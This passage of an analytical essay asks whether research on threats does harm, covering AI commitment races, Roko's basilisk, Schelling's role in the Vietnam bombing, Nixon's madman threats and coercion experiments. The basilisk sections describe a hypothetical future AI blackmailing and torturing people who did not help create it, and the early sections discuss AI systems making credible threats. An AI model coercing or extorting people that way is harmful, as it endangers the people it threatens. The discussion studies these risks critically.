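One suggested defence is for a driver to wear a blindfold, since the other driver gains nothing by throwing out his steering wheel if he knows it won't be seen. But the other driver has to see the blindfold, and a driver who puts one on has in effect committed himself to ignoring whatever the other does. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, posted in April 2025, proposed a similar defence for superintelligent AI, arguing that an AI could resist the pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw,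 though he still thought that his method might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

### Roko's basilisk

In 2010, a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, that seemed to endanger anyone who read it. He argued that a sufficiently powerful future AI would have an incentive to torture people who had imagined it but not worked to create it. The AI would have no reason to punish people who had never thought of it, because its threats could not have influenced them. The forum's wiki entry, *Roko's basilisk*, explains that the argument is named after a legendary reptile that kills with a single glance.

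To explain how an AI that doesn't exist yet could threaten anyone, Roko relied on decision theories in which two agents can influence each other without any contact, because each can work out how the other reasons. According to the wiki, he was using a decision theory proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, to argue against Yudkowsky's informal description of an ideal goal for AI.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. IFLScience's *Roko's Basilisk* quotes his 2010 comment, which told Roko not to think in detail about superintelligences deciding whether to blackmail him, because only such thinking could give them a motive to follow through. Yudkowsky later said that yelling had been foolish, and that he had been shocked that someone who believed he had found such a dangerous idea would post it in public. He has denied that he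 considered Roko's own argument a real danger, but the 2010 comment does warn readers against a way of thinking.

Most people on the forum rejected the argument. According to the wiki entry, they objected that once the AI exists, torturing people would waste resources because it cannot affect whether the AI comes to exist. Some decision theories do allow an agent to carry out such a threat anyway, but it is not clear that an agent who follows them can be blackmailed. Even if it can, the two sides would need to share a great deal of information and trust. A human reader would struggle to provide these, because he can't predict a superintelligence well enough to tell whether it would carry out the threat. If he would behave the same way in either case, the AI gains nothing from being disposed to carry it out.

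The ban did not stop the argument from spreading. RationalWiki's entry on the basilisk says that people commonly called it "the Forbidden Post" in the following months. It got its present name in early 2011, which began trending on Google by late 2012. A forum answer in *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama* (2022) blames the spread on RationalWiki's high position in search results. Journalists who looked up LessWrong found the story there and repeated it, while LessWrong's members had little chance to explain that most of them thought the argument was wrong. IFLScience's headline advertises a banned thought experiment that readers might regret reading about.

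Nobody knows how far the argument would have spread without the ban, although most forum posts are soon forgotten. An argument like this can harm people by frightening them, even if nobody will ever carry out the threat. Roko wrote that one person at the Singularity Institute, the AI research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, had terrible nightmares about being punished in this way. Deleting the argument may spare some people that fear, but those who have already read it lose the chance to read why others think it fails.

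### Does a policy of refusal solve the problem?

Yudkowsky thinks that commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to commitments. Suppose he and another person have $10 to divide, and the other person threatens to leave both with nothing unless he gets $6. Yudkowsky, who considers $5 fair, would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so he would have done better to ask for $5. If he demanded $9, Yudkowsky would agree slightly less than 5/9 of the time. Demanding more than $5 would therefore lower the other person's average share, even if he committed first.

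This policy also makes honest disagreements less harmful. The AI system with the small fuel tank could accept the other's demand for 6.67 tonnes just under three quarters of the time. They would fail to agree in about a quarter of such encounters, which is bad but much better than going to war every time. The policy also solves the problem of the basilisk, because the AI has no reason to threaten a reader who would do nothing for it, whatever it threatened.

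Refusing to give in to threats can still go wrong, as the philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people share a desert island. One has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he makes the other his slave. The slave frees himself by visibly becoming someone who always ignores threats. One day the man with the bomb forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die. Parfit argues that it was rational to become a person who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this one.

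Another difficulty is that a threatener can reason in the same way. He might commit to punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs from his own, hoping that others will adopt his idea to avoid punishment. If he commits before learning how they respond to threats, their policy of refusal comes too late to deter him. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid such traps. His critics ask why such agents should all settle on the same notion of fairness when each may start with different beliefs about the others.

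Kokotajlo agrees with much of Yudkowsky's reply. He thinks that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle these situations well, but he is not confident that the first powerful AI systems will be such agents. He says that developers who asked experts for a theory of rationality today would probably get a standard one that tells an agent to make the best of whatever others have already committed to. An agent that follows such a theory gives in to credible threats.

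A more ordinary problem is that people may not be able to stick to a refusal. A father can understand why paying ransoms encourages kidnapping and still pay to free his daughter. His understanding will not deter a kidnapper who expects him to pay.

### Which knowledge is dangerous to have?

A target is most at risk from knowing about a particular demand, if the threatener can see that the target knows and expects the target to give in. General knowledge about threats carries much less risk. An extortionist usually can't tell which shopkeepers have read Schelling, so their reading doesn't attract him. A shopkeeper who has read Schelling may decide to require a second signature on large cheques. The shopkeeper would then do well to advertise that rule and keep the amount in the safe private.

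AI systems could be an exception if other agents can inspect them. A threatener might then see exactly what a system has learned and how it would respond. It would be safer for such a system to settle on a good response to threats before it studied who might threaten it. Kokotajlo has similarly suggested that an AI put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents may have committed to until it has found a sound way of bargaining. The drawback, as with Schelling's soldiers, is that someone may threaten the system while it is not paying attention, and carry out the threat because they think the system heard them.

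## What did Cold War research on threats do to policy?

During the Cold War, some of the people who developed the theory of threats also advised the American officials who made threats. Their influence on policy is a good place to look for evidence of whether such research can cause conflict.

In *The Wizards of Armageddon*, Kaplan (1983) describes the small group of strategists who shaped American plans for using nuclear weapons. Many of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded mostly by the Air Force until 1962. Clifton had accounts like this one in mind when he warned about naive users of idealised models. The charge most relevant to research on threats is Kaplan's argument that Schelling's ideas about violence as a form of bargaining shaped the American bombing of North Vietnam, and that Schelling himself was "stumped" when he had to apply them to a real war.

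Kaplan repeated the charge in 2005, when Schelling won the Nobel prize in economics. In an article excerpted in History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, he wrote that Schelling played a "crucial role" in formulating the strategies of "controlled escalation" and "punitive bombing" that took the United States into the war.

### Rolling Thunder

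Schelling distinguished coercive violence from brute force by its purpose. In an example that Military Strategy Magazine takes from *Arms and Influence*, soldiers who hunted down Comanches to exterminate them were using brute force, while soldiers who raided Comanche villages to make the survivors behave were using coercion. People give in to coercion because they expect more pain, so a coercer should keep most of his power to hurt in reserve. This idea suited a government that wanted to pressure Communist countries without starting a nuclear war, because it could inflict a little pain and add more until the other side gave in.

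*Some Like it Cold* (Sent, 2006) describes how Schelling came to advise the Pentagon. In the late 1940s he befriended the lawyer John McNaughton while they worked together in Paris on the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to Europe. In the winter of 1960–61 the Defense Department offered Schelling a post in arms control. He turned it down, recommended McNaughton instead and promised to advise him on weapons and strategy. McNaughton later became one of Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's closest advisers on Vietnam.

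In 1964 McNaughton asked Schelling how to make North Vietnam stop supporting the insurgency in the South. According to Kaplan, they needed a demand that North Vietnam would obey, that Washington could soon check, and that North Vietnam could not simply defy again once the bombing stopped. They talked for more than an hour without finding one. Schelling did advise that the bombing last no more than a few weeks. Sent also reports that Schelling told McNamara to allow three weeks for results.

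The campaign, Operation Rolling Thunder, began in March 1965. President Lyndon Johnson and McNamara controlled it closely from Washington and added targets step by step. By the time Johnson ended it on 31 October 1968, he was convinced that airpower could not win the war. Clodfelter, in *Air Power and Limited War*, concluded that the bombing did little to achieve Johnson's goal of an independent, stable and non-Communist South Vietnam, partly because of the political controls Johnson placed on it. Clodfelter (2015), in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy*, estimates that the United States dropped a million tons of bombs on North Vietnam during Rolling Thunder and the two Linebacker campaigns of 1972.

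An incident from the first months shows how badly the signalling could fail. The United States stopped bombing for five days in May 1965, received no response it found acceptable and started again. According to Cooper (2017) in *When Narratives Clash*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk compared the pause to a phone call to Hanoi that nobody there had picked up. Townsend Hoopes, a Defense Department official who recorded the remark, added that Rusk did not explain why the United States had not waited a little longer for an answer.

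Accounts differ on when Schelling's ideas entered the planning. Kaplan writes in a 2005 article that Johnson and McNamara adopted them in the early months of 1964. Sent starts her account in August 1964, when Johnson ordered air strikes after reported attacks on two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, and places the consultation after them. The order matters because a consultation in the spring could have influenced whether to bomb at all. After August, American planes had already bombed the North once, and officials were deciding how to go on. Sent relies on Kaplan for much of this story, so her account does little to corroborate his.

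### Would the bombing have happened anyway?

Schelling later said that his theories had never directly influenced American Cold War policy. Military Strategy Magazine reports that his biographer Robert Dodge vigorously challenges Kaplan's account and that the full extent of Schelling's involvement remains unclear. It says only that his theories "presumably" helped shape what McNaughton expected from the bombing. The political theorist Sonja Amadae, quoted by Sent, goes much further, writing that McNamara found in Schelling someone who could supply the counsel and methods he needed to run the department.

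Daniel Ellsberg was in a good position to judge whether the theorists had shaped the bombing, because he had been Schelling's student, had written about threats himself, and worked for McNaughton at the Pentagon while officials were planning it. He addressed the question in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (Ellsberg, 1970), a discussion paper he wrote the year before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, the government's secret history of the war. The bombing closely resembled the models of Schelling and of Herman Kahn, another RAND strategist, he notes, and some people had therefore guessed that officials were deliberately applying them. Ellsberg thought this "highly unlikely". Two presidential advisers, Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, had already proposed coercing North Vietnam in 1961, if the need arose, and both were still influential in 1964. Ellsberg thought it more plausible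 that the theorists had put into general terms what officials around them already assumed.

Ellsberg seems to have had little interest in clearing anyone, including his old teacher. By 1970 he had turned against the war, and in his paper he called the bombing strategy "a rotten idea" and criticised the theory at length.

Officials could also have got the idea from other sources, such as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States got the Soviet Union to remove nuclear missiles from Cuba by blockading the island and threatening to attack. The journalist Henry Brandon suggested that this success had inspired the approach to North Vietnam. Ellsberg doubted it at first, because the Cuban plan was meant to work before anyone fired a shot, while the plan for Vietnam relied on violence from the beginning. He changed his mind after looking again at Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis,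 in which McNamara argues for a blockade because it was limited pressure that the United States could increase as needed. Officials made much the same case for gradual bombing in late 1964.

Officials also drew on personal experience. *Tempered by war* (Basha i Novosejt and McNulty, 2022) examines how the military experiences of Rostow, McNaughton and a third official, Roger Hilsman, shaped their views on Vietnam. Rostow had helped choose bombing targets in Europe during the Second World War, so he had reason to be interested in airpower without reading a book on bargaining.

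Without Schelling's theory, the United States would therefore probably still have bombed North Vietnam. The theory may have had more influence on how it bombed. The main alternative to gradual bombing came from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who wanted a sudden, heavy attack on targets including the port of Haiphong and an airfield near Hanoi. McNaughton called their plan "full/fast squeeze" and the gradual one "progressive squeeze-and-talk". Ellsberg believed that the Joint Chiefs' plan would have worked no better and would have been an unprecedented disaster. If the theory helped lead officials to choose gradual bombing, it may have prevented something worse. It may also have made them more willing to enter the war, since they had less reason to hesitate if they thought they could stop at any point.

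Kahn worried about such overconfidence in his 1965 book *On Escalation*, writing that the Cuban crisis and the Gulf of Tonkin strikes might have given some policymakers a greater sense of skill and control than the facts justified. Schelling was more enthusiastic. In *Arms and Influence* he called the Tonkin strikes "an expressive bit of repartee" and praised the pilots' part in that night's diplomacy. He was less sure about the later bombing, which seemed to have little diplomacy accompanying it. If Johnson had followed Schelling's advice to limit the bombing to a few weeks, the campaign would have ended in the spring of 1965.

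### Why the threat failed

In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a March 1959 lecture that RAND later published (Ellsberg 1968), Ellsberg analysed a game much like Clifton's. He argued that the target should comply when the likelihood of punishment exceeds a threshold, which he calls the "critical risk" in his 1970 paper.

Suppose a government would lose 10 points if it were punished for refusing a demand. If it would lose 2 points by complying, it should give in once it thinks punishment is more than 20 percent likely. If it would lose 9, it should hold out until it is 90 percent sure of punishment. If it would lose more than 10, it should refuse even when punishment is certain.

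Ellsberg thought that North Vietnam's critical risk was much higher than the Soviet Union's had been over Cuba, and that its leaders had good reason to think the worst punishment unlikely. Johnson had just won an enormous majority by campaigning against an opponent who wanted to bomb. Hanoi could see that American voters did not want a large war in Asia.

| | Cuba, 1962 | North Vietnam, 1964–65 |
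| --- | --- | --- |
| What Washington wanted withdrawn | Missiles | People who had moved south to fight or organise |
| Could American force remove them? | Yes, officials believed | No |
| Cost to the other side of giving in | Painful, but not vital | A struggle its leaders considered vital |
| Support in the United States | Broad and firm | Doubtful from the start |
| What Washington told the other side | A private ultimatum, and a promise to remove American missiles from Turkey | Vague warnings and no precise demand |

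Officials drew up lists of demands for North Vietnam, such as an end to infiltration and to radio contact with the guerrillas. But they disagreed about how much to ask for and could not enforce most of the demands, so they did not give Hanoi a precise list in 1964 or 1965.

The campaign also fell short of Schelling's own conditions. In Military Strategy Magazine's summary, coercion requires a conflict in which both sides have room to bargain, a believable threat severe enough to outweigh the benefits of refusing, a believable promise to stop if the target complies, and a definite deadline that leaves enough time to comply. A government cannot promise to stop when it gets what it wants if it has not decided what that is. McNaughton's question to Schelling in effect tested whether the bombing met these conditions, and an adviser who took the theory seriously could have told McNamara that the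 two men's failure to answer it was a good reason not to bomb.

Ellsberg nevertheless thought the theorists would have been poor teachers. They nearly always described a conflict as a duel between the President and a single opponent, and left out the politics and bureaucracy on both sides. They were also much too confident that governments could send each other clear signals. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Schelling* (2005) makes a similar criticism, although it describes Schelling's part in the Vietnam War as exaggerated. A bombing campaign affects many people with different interests in the target country, and it can strengthen the hardliners.

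According to the magazine, which draws on Dodge's biography, Schelling explained the failure by saying that the United States had wanted to show the Viet Cong, the guerrillas in the South, that it could bear more pain than they could, "but they weren't rational". Ellsberg's account suggests that refusing was a reasonable choice for the leaders in Hanoi, because they cared more about the outcome than the Americans did, knew it, and correctly expected American support for the war to weaken.

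The theorists also had an incomplete picture of their best example, the Cuban Missile Crisis. The promise to remove the missiles from Turkey was secret, and although people guessed at it, the public had no confirmation until Robert Kennedy's memoir appeared in 1969. When Schelling and Kahn wrote their books on coercion in the mid-1960s, the crisis looked like a success for threats alone. McNamara and Bundy had helped manage the crisis, so they had less excuse for reading it that way.

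### Did a lecture teach Nixon to act mad?

The Vietnam War is mainly evidence about whether models mislead their users. President Richard Nixon's "madman" threats are better evidence about whether research makes threats more credible, because a theorist had explained the technique to someone who later used it.

In his 1959 lecture, Ellsberg gives four ways to make a threat believable when carrying it out would also harm the threatener. The threatener can commit himself irrevocably, put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational. Ellsberg adds that Hitler appeared irrational by actually being so. Ellsberg gave another public lecture that year called "The Political Uses of Madness".

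In History News Network's *Did Thomas C. Schelling Invent the Madman Theory?*, the historian Jeffrey Kimball reports that Ellsberg spoke on blackmail and madness in 1959 to a seminar run by Henry Kissinger, then at Harvard. Ten years later Kissinger became Nixon's national security adviser. In 1972 he told a Defense Department official that Nixon wanted opponents to believe the two of them might be "crazy" and capable of going much further, according to a declassified record described in History News Network's *Kissinger Memo from 1972*. The strategy involved pushing "so many chips into the pot" that opponents would back down.

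Ellsberg's contact with Kissinger is well documented, but there is much less evidence that it influenced what Kissinger did. Kissinger knew about the idea before Ellsberg's visit. His 1957 book *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* discussed a "strategy of ambiguity", which he said the Soviet Union used. He criticised the American version because an enemy who could not tell what the United States would do might conclude that it would not resist. According to Kimball, Kissinger began to support the madman theory only while working for Nixon.

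Nixon also learned about using threats from political leaders. As Eisenhower's vice president, he watched the administration threaten massive nuclear retaliation without saying exactly what would provoke it. He also admired the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, whose reputation for rashness, Nixon said, "scared the hell out of people". H. R. Haldeman, later his chief of staff, recalled Nixon explaining the madman theory to him during the 1968 campaign, before Kissinger had joined them. Kimball traces the basic method to a Hittite king of the second millennium BC, who threatened to destroy a hostage-taker along with his land. Kimball also finds no sign that Ellsberg, Schelling or the other strategists of the late 1950s recommended acting mad, although they analysed it.

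The third of the five links in the chain from publication to harm is the weakest here, because Kissinger and Nixon could have learned most of the lecture's content elsewhere. Nixon would probably have made the same threats if Ellsberg had never given the lecture. It might still have helped Kissinger carry out the policy better, for instance by clearly explaining why it could work, but Kimball reports no evidence of this.

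Kimball concludes that the madman threats did not work in Vietnam. They could still have done harm. In October 1969 Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces to put pressure on Moscow and Hanoi. Such an alert can cause an accident or a misunderstanding even if the other side never gives in.

### Research that made war less likely

The same group of theorists also studied how war might start when neither side wanted it. Suppose a country would lose 40 by striking first and 100 if its rival struck first. If it waits, its expected loss is 100 times the chance that the rival attacks, so striking first looks better if that chance is above 40 percent. The rival can make the same calculation, and each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid.

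Now suppose both countries keep their missiles where a first strike cannot destroy them. Whoever attacks will suffer retaliation and, to use invented figures, might lose 95 rather than 40. Waiting is then better unless a country is more than 95 percent sure that an attack is coming. Schelling thought it more important to protect missiles than cities because a country that can destroy its rival's weapons has a reason to attack early.

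Schelling analyzed a situation in which each side worries that the other will attack irrationally. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, calls this analysis the first significant game model in international relations. So at least one influential model from this period did not assume that each side trusted the other to act rationally.

This work had practical uses. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, concluded in the 1950s that the Soviet Union could destroy American bombers at their overseas bases in a surprise attack, and the Air Force came to depend less on those bases. Kaplan presents Wohlstetter's reasoning as influenced by game theory. O'Neill replies that generals have always tried to see things from the enemy's side. If he is right, someone in the Air Force might have reached the same conclusion without RAND, though perhaps later. The Navy had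 its own reasons to want missile submarines, which are very hard to find and attack, and would probably have built them anyway.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin applied this reasoning to relations with the Soviet Union. They treated arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, limit the damage if it came and reduce the cost of preparing for it. Reducing the number of weapons was only one way to pursue these aims, and it could sometimes make war more likely. If each side cut its well-protected missiles from 100 to five, one side might be tempted to try to destroy the other's five. The book gave governments a reason to cooperate on particular weapons while remaining enemies.

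The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences fits this way of thinking. A country with good defences might hope to strike first and then block a weakened retaliation, so both sides could be safer if neither had them. But missile defences were also very expensive and did not work well, which gave both governments another reason to limit them. The theory probably helped American officials see weak defences of their own as worth agreeing to. It is harder to say whether the treaty would have failed without the theory.

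Schelling was also an early supporter of a direct communication link between Washington and Moscow. The two governments set one up in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, had also campaigned for a link in print, and the delays of 1962 would have convinced almost anyone that one was needed. Still, governments can adopt an idea more quickly after a crisis if someone has already worked it out.

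These benefits, like the harms, are hard to attribute to the research. Nobody can point to a war that a protected missile or a telephone line prevented. It would be unfair to blame Schelling for Rolling Thunder because he knew McNaughton, and then demand stricter proof before giving him any credit for arms control. On the available evidence, his theory seems somewhat more closely linked to arms control than to Rolling Thunder, since he and Halperin recommended an arms control programme that governments later adopted in part, while he did not recommend three and a half years of bombing.

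### Kahn's defence of studying nuclear war

Many people thought the research was dangerous whatever it recommended, because discussing nuclear war calmly would make it more acceptable. Kahn attracted much of this criticism. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* compared possible outcomes by how many millions of people would die and how quickly a country could recover. A reviewer in *Scientific American* called the book a moral tract on mass murder.

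Kahn replied to his critics in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962). He began with the forced prostitution of girls in Victorian England, which he thought had lasted so long partly because respectable people would not talk about it. He argued that refusing to think about nuclear war would not make the danger go away either. He asked critics who disliked his icy rationality whether they would prefer a warm, human error.

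His strongest point is that the armed forces were preparing for nuclear war whether or not civilians wrote about it. At the end of 1960 they completed a plan to attack China along with the Soviet Union, even if China had taken no part in the war. Without people like Kahn, the United States would still have had such a plan, but fewer outsiders would have been able to criticise it. This defence is weaker for research that creates a new danger. For example, if nobody has yet found a way for an AI system to make its threats credible, not writing about the problem might delay the discovery.

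War games offer some evidence on whether familiarity made officials casual about nuclear weapons. In 1961 the Pentagon sponsored several large simulations of a crisis over Berlin, which Schelling ran at Camp David. The players included McNaughton, Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy, the President's national security adviser. Schelling wrote provocative scenarios, but according to Sent neither side would start a war or seriously consider using nuclear weapons.

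This suggests that officials could study nuclear war without becoming keen to fight one. The players were probably cautious before they arrived, so they may have learned little from the games. They were also only playing. According to research by Graham Allison that Ellsberg cites, many of Kennedy's advisers put the chance of nuclear war at around one in three during the Cuban crisis a year later. They still pressed on with the blockade and the ultimatum, which Ellsberg thought "culpably irresponsible" given how high they believed the risk was. Bundy was involved in both the games and the crisis, so a player's restraint at Camp David is a poor guide to what he would risk in a real crisis.

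The games could also have made officials too confident that they could manage a confrontation. McNaughton and Bundy both later supported gradual bombing in Vietnam. Kahn's warning about an exaggerated sense of control would apply to rehearsed crises as much as to real ones, but there is no direct evidence that the games made officials overconfident.

### Did game theory shape nuclear strategy?

O'Neill rejects many historians' claim that game theory strongly influenced nuclear strategy in the 1950s, calling it a myth. He checked the works that writers cited as evidence and found that most used no game theory. Some described war games, in which people play the parts of governments, and others compared foreign policy with poker. Several contained tables of payoffs but analysed them with an older method, in which a decision-maker guesses the probability of each of the opponent's moves and chooses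 the best response. In game theory, those probabilities must be derived from the analysis, because the opponent is reasoning too.

O'Neill also cites a survey of 177 nuclear strategists outside government that found only two mathematicians, and a 1965 estimate by Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, which Kahn helped found. Brennan estimated that the institute's reports might fill twenty feet of shelf, but that only a handful of pages discussed concepts from game theory. Even the game of Chicken, which seems typical of Cold War strategy, came from critics of the arms race. Bertrand Russell used the dare as an analogy in 1957, and the peace activist Anatol Rapoport published it as a table of payoffs in 1965, after strategists had settled most of their main ideas.

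O'Neill's findings are good evidence against the claim that strategists derived their policies from equations, but much weaker evidence against Kaplan's charge about Vietnam. Schelling's ideas about commitment and graduated pain need hardly any mathematics, and he could pass them on to McNaughton in conversation. O'Neill looked mainly for published models, so he could easily miss this kind of influence.

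According to O'Neill, Rapoport thought that the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect that they could solve nuclear dilemmas by abstract reasoning. In *How Reason Almost Lost Its Mind* (2013), a history of Cold War social science, Erickson and colleagues similarly describe how many intellectuals came to equate rationality with following formal rules, at the expense of judgement. An official could absorb this attitude without reading any game theory, and it would be hard to find in the minutes of a meeting.

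The planning of Rolling Thunder fits this suggestion only in part. Ellsberg thought that officials shared some of the theorists' unrealistic assumptions, especially about sending signals. But he observed that they were well aware of complications that the models left out. They went ahead with the bombing even though they worried that the government in Saigon might collapse, that China might enter the war and that voters would not support them.

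## When do models of perfectly rational agents do harm?

Rolling Thunder was a single campaign, and it is hard to tell how much any theory affected it. Experiments compare real people more directly with the parties in an idealised rational model.

An adviser who relies on a model of perfectly rational agents may wrongly predict what an opponent will do. He may also neglect what the model leaves out, such as anger, fairness, domestic politics and misperception. Learning the model may also make him more selfish or quicker to expect selfishness from others.

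### When a wrong prediction leads to a bad threat

In the threat game, if the target gives in, it loses 5 and the committed threatener gains 5. If the target refuses, it loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. An adviser who assumes the target is perfectly rational expects it to give in, so he recommends the threat.

Suppose 75 percent of real targets refuse. The threatener then averages −0.25 and the target −8.75. An adviser who knew the refusal rate would have advised against the threat, leaving both sides with 0. The mistake hurts the target far more than the threatener, who may be slow to notice it. In four threats he can expect to lose 6 from three refusals and gain 5 from one success, and he could easily mistake the net loss of 1 for bad luck.

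Correcting a wrong prediction does not always change the advice. If fewer than 5/7 of targets refuse, the threat is still profitable on average, so a better-informed adviser who cared only about the client would also recommend it.

The target's adviser can make a similar mistake. A perfectly rational threatener who has not committed himself would back down after a refusal, so the adviser tells the target to refuse. But an angry threatener may carry out the threat anyway, and the target loses 10 instead of 5. Clifton points out that people act similarly when they refuse unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game, giving up money to punish someone when it is too late to change the offer.

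### How often do people refuse a bad offer?

Werner Güth and two colleagues published the first Ultimatum Game experiment in 1982, and researchers have repeated it many times since. The economist Colin Camerer reviewed the results in his 2003 book *Behavioral Game Theory*. Proposers typically offer 40 to 50 percent of the money. Responders rarely refuse such offers, but they refuse offers below 20 percent about half the time.

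Suppose an adviser tells a proposer with $10 to offer only $1, because a rational responder would rather have $1 than nothing. If half of responders refuse, the proposer averages $4.50 and the responder 50 cents. With an offer of $5, each would almost certainly have got $5. Most proposers make a fairly generous offer without any advice, so the model does worse here than ordinary intuition.

But refusal rates vary a lot. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half. The Machiguenga of Peru hardly ever refused, even when the offer was low. Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the game in villages in north-east India with sums worth months of wages, and found that refusals almost disappeared as the stakes rose. An adviser who expected half of people to refuse a poor offer, based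 on experiments with students, would also have been wrong in these places.

The experiments show that many people will pay to punish unfairness, but not what share of targets will refuse a threat. A responder who refuses an offer gives up a windfall, whereas a target who refuses may lose something he already has.

### Do threats make both sides poorer?

In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss published an experiment in which being able to threaten left both sides worse off. Their participants, women who worked for the Bell Telephone company, played in pairs. Each ran an imaginary trucking firm that earned 60 cents a trip, minus a cent for every second the trip took. Each truck could take a short route or a long one. The short route had a stretch where only one truck could pass at a time, so pairs did best by taking turns. The long route took so much time that it always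 lost money. In some pairs, one or both players had a gate that could block the other's truck on the short route.

Over 20 trips, pairs with no gates earned about $2 between them. Pairs in which one player had a gate lost about $4, and pairs in which both had one lost almost $9. Even the owner of the only gate lost more than $1 on average, while players in the same position without a gate gained more than $1. Having a gate left players worse off on average, even though a player who trusted her own judgment might have welcomed one because she would never have to close it.

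Critics doubted that threats were to blame. Harold Kelley pointed out that closing a gate both threatens harm and causes it. When he and two colleagues separated warnings from punishments in a later version of the game, threats did less damage and sometimes helped the players coordinate. The money in the original experiment was also imaginary. Philip Gallo reported in 1966 that pairs who played for substantial real money cooperated much more. The original result is therefore better evidence about the effects of giving people a way to hurt each other when little is at stake than about the effects of threats alone.

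### Harm can make people readier to fight

Coercion is supposed to work by making resistance worse for the target. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) tested whether it can instead make the target more willing to resist. In February 2016 they asked 1,761 Americans, recruited online, to read about a dispute with China over American military flights in the East China Sea. Some read only the background, while others also read about a recent incident. Everyone then answered questions about how far the United States should go to defend its claims.

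Of the people who read that China had shot down an American plane and killed the pilot, 64 percent were willing to use military force, compared with 40 percent of those who read about no incident. The share willing to accept some military deaths was also higher, at 38 percent compared with 27 percent. People who read about the attack also expected about ten more American deaths in future, which should have made standing firm less attractive if they were considering only the likely losses.

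People also learn about an attacker from an attack, and a perfectly rational person might become more resolute on learning that China was more aggressive than he had thought. To account for this, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang wrote two further versions in which a Chinese plane made the same dangerous passes at an American one. In one version the planes narrowly missed each other, and in the other they collided and the American pilot died. Respondents drew similar conclusions about China's intentions from both, but support for force was 46 percent after the near miss and 58 percent after the collision. Respondents were also more willing to bear economic costs after the collision, though the increases in tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war were too small to rule out chance.

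In another version, a pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm. This did not make respondents any more willing to fight, so their willingness depended on a rival having caused the death, not simply on wanting to make an earlier loss seem worthwhile.

This behaviour isn't necessarily irrational, since a country that backs down after an attack may invite another. Concern for reputation could come from calculation, a culture of honour or anger, and Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang do not think anyone can yet tell these apart. Respondents who read about the attack or the collision gave much more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, but the evidence that they cared more about reputation was weaker. A model of rational agents can include concern for reputation, but one that includes only the losses from the present dispute will miss it.

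The respondents were also members of the public answering questions about an imaginary incident, and China had not made a demand of them. Leaders may show more restraint. When the Soviet Union shot down an American plane during the Cuban missile crisis and killed the pilot, Kennedy resisted pressure from his commanders to strike back and offered Khrushchev a deal.

*The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (Powers and Altman, 2022) reports two experiments on reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be taking away one's freedom to choose. In each experiment, some participants faced a threat, while others faced the same choice with the same consequences, but nobody had imposed it on them. The comparison is roughly between leaving a fishing ground because a neighbour will sink your boats and leaving because storms will sink them. Participants who faced a threat gave in less often, and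 more of them supported aggression against the opponent.

People who care only about outcomes would make the same choice in both cases if giving in did not affect what happened to them later. Powers and Altman say they controlled for reputation and several other rational reasons to resist. Their result therefore suggests that some targets would refuse even a threat that was credible, severe and unlikely to recur.

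Studies of public health give a more mixed picture of reactance. *Rather than inducing psychological reactance, requiring vaccination strengthens intentions to vaccinate* reports a survey and three experiments in which people were more willing to get vaccinated if it was compulsory than if they were free to choose. Even people especially prone to reactance responded this way. In *Words that trigger*, a meta-analysis of health messages covering 10,658 people, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) note that earlier research reached inconsistent conclusions about how reactance affects persuasion. People may accept pressure from a health authority that they would resent from an enemy, so an adviser should not assume that every demand will provoke defiance.

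### What a simple model of a dispute leaves out

Rational parties can also fail to agree because they judge their chances in a war differently, as Russia and Japan did in 1904. Clifton describes a proposal by the political scientist Robert Powell for settling a dispute over something that cannot be divided, such as a territory, but it depends on the parties agreeing about those chances. If two countries trusted the same war simulator, they could use it to decide who gets the territory, with the same odds as a real war, and avoid the losses of fighting.

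Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. The first country thinks it has a 75 percent chance of winning, but its rival thinks the first country's chance is 45 percent. So the first country won't accept less than 65, and the rival won't let it have more than 55.

If an adviser to the first country assumes that the rival shares his estimate, he will think the rival expects only 15 from war, and he might recommend demanding 80. The rival will refuse, although it is reasoning rationally from its own estimate. The adviser may then conclude that the rival's leaders are irrational, as Schelling did about the Viet Cong.

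Models that treat each country as a single person also leave out domestic politics, as Ellsberg complained. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) argues that Chinese leaders who denounce foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A foreign adviser who looks only at the military balance may expect China to back down even after its leaders have made backing down unpopular at home.

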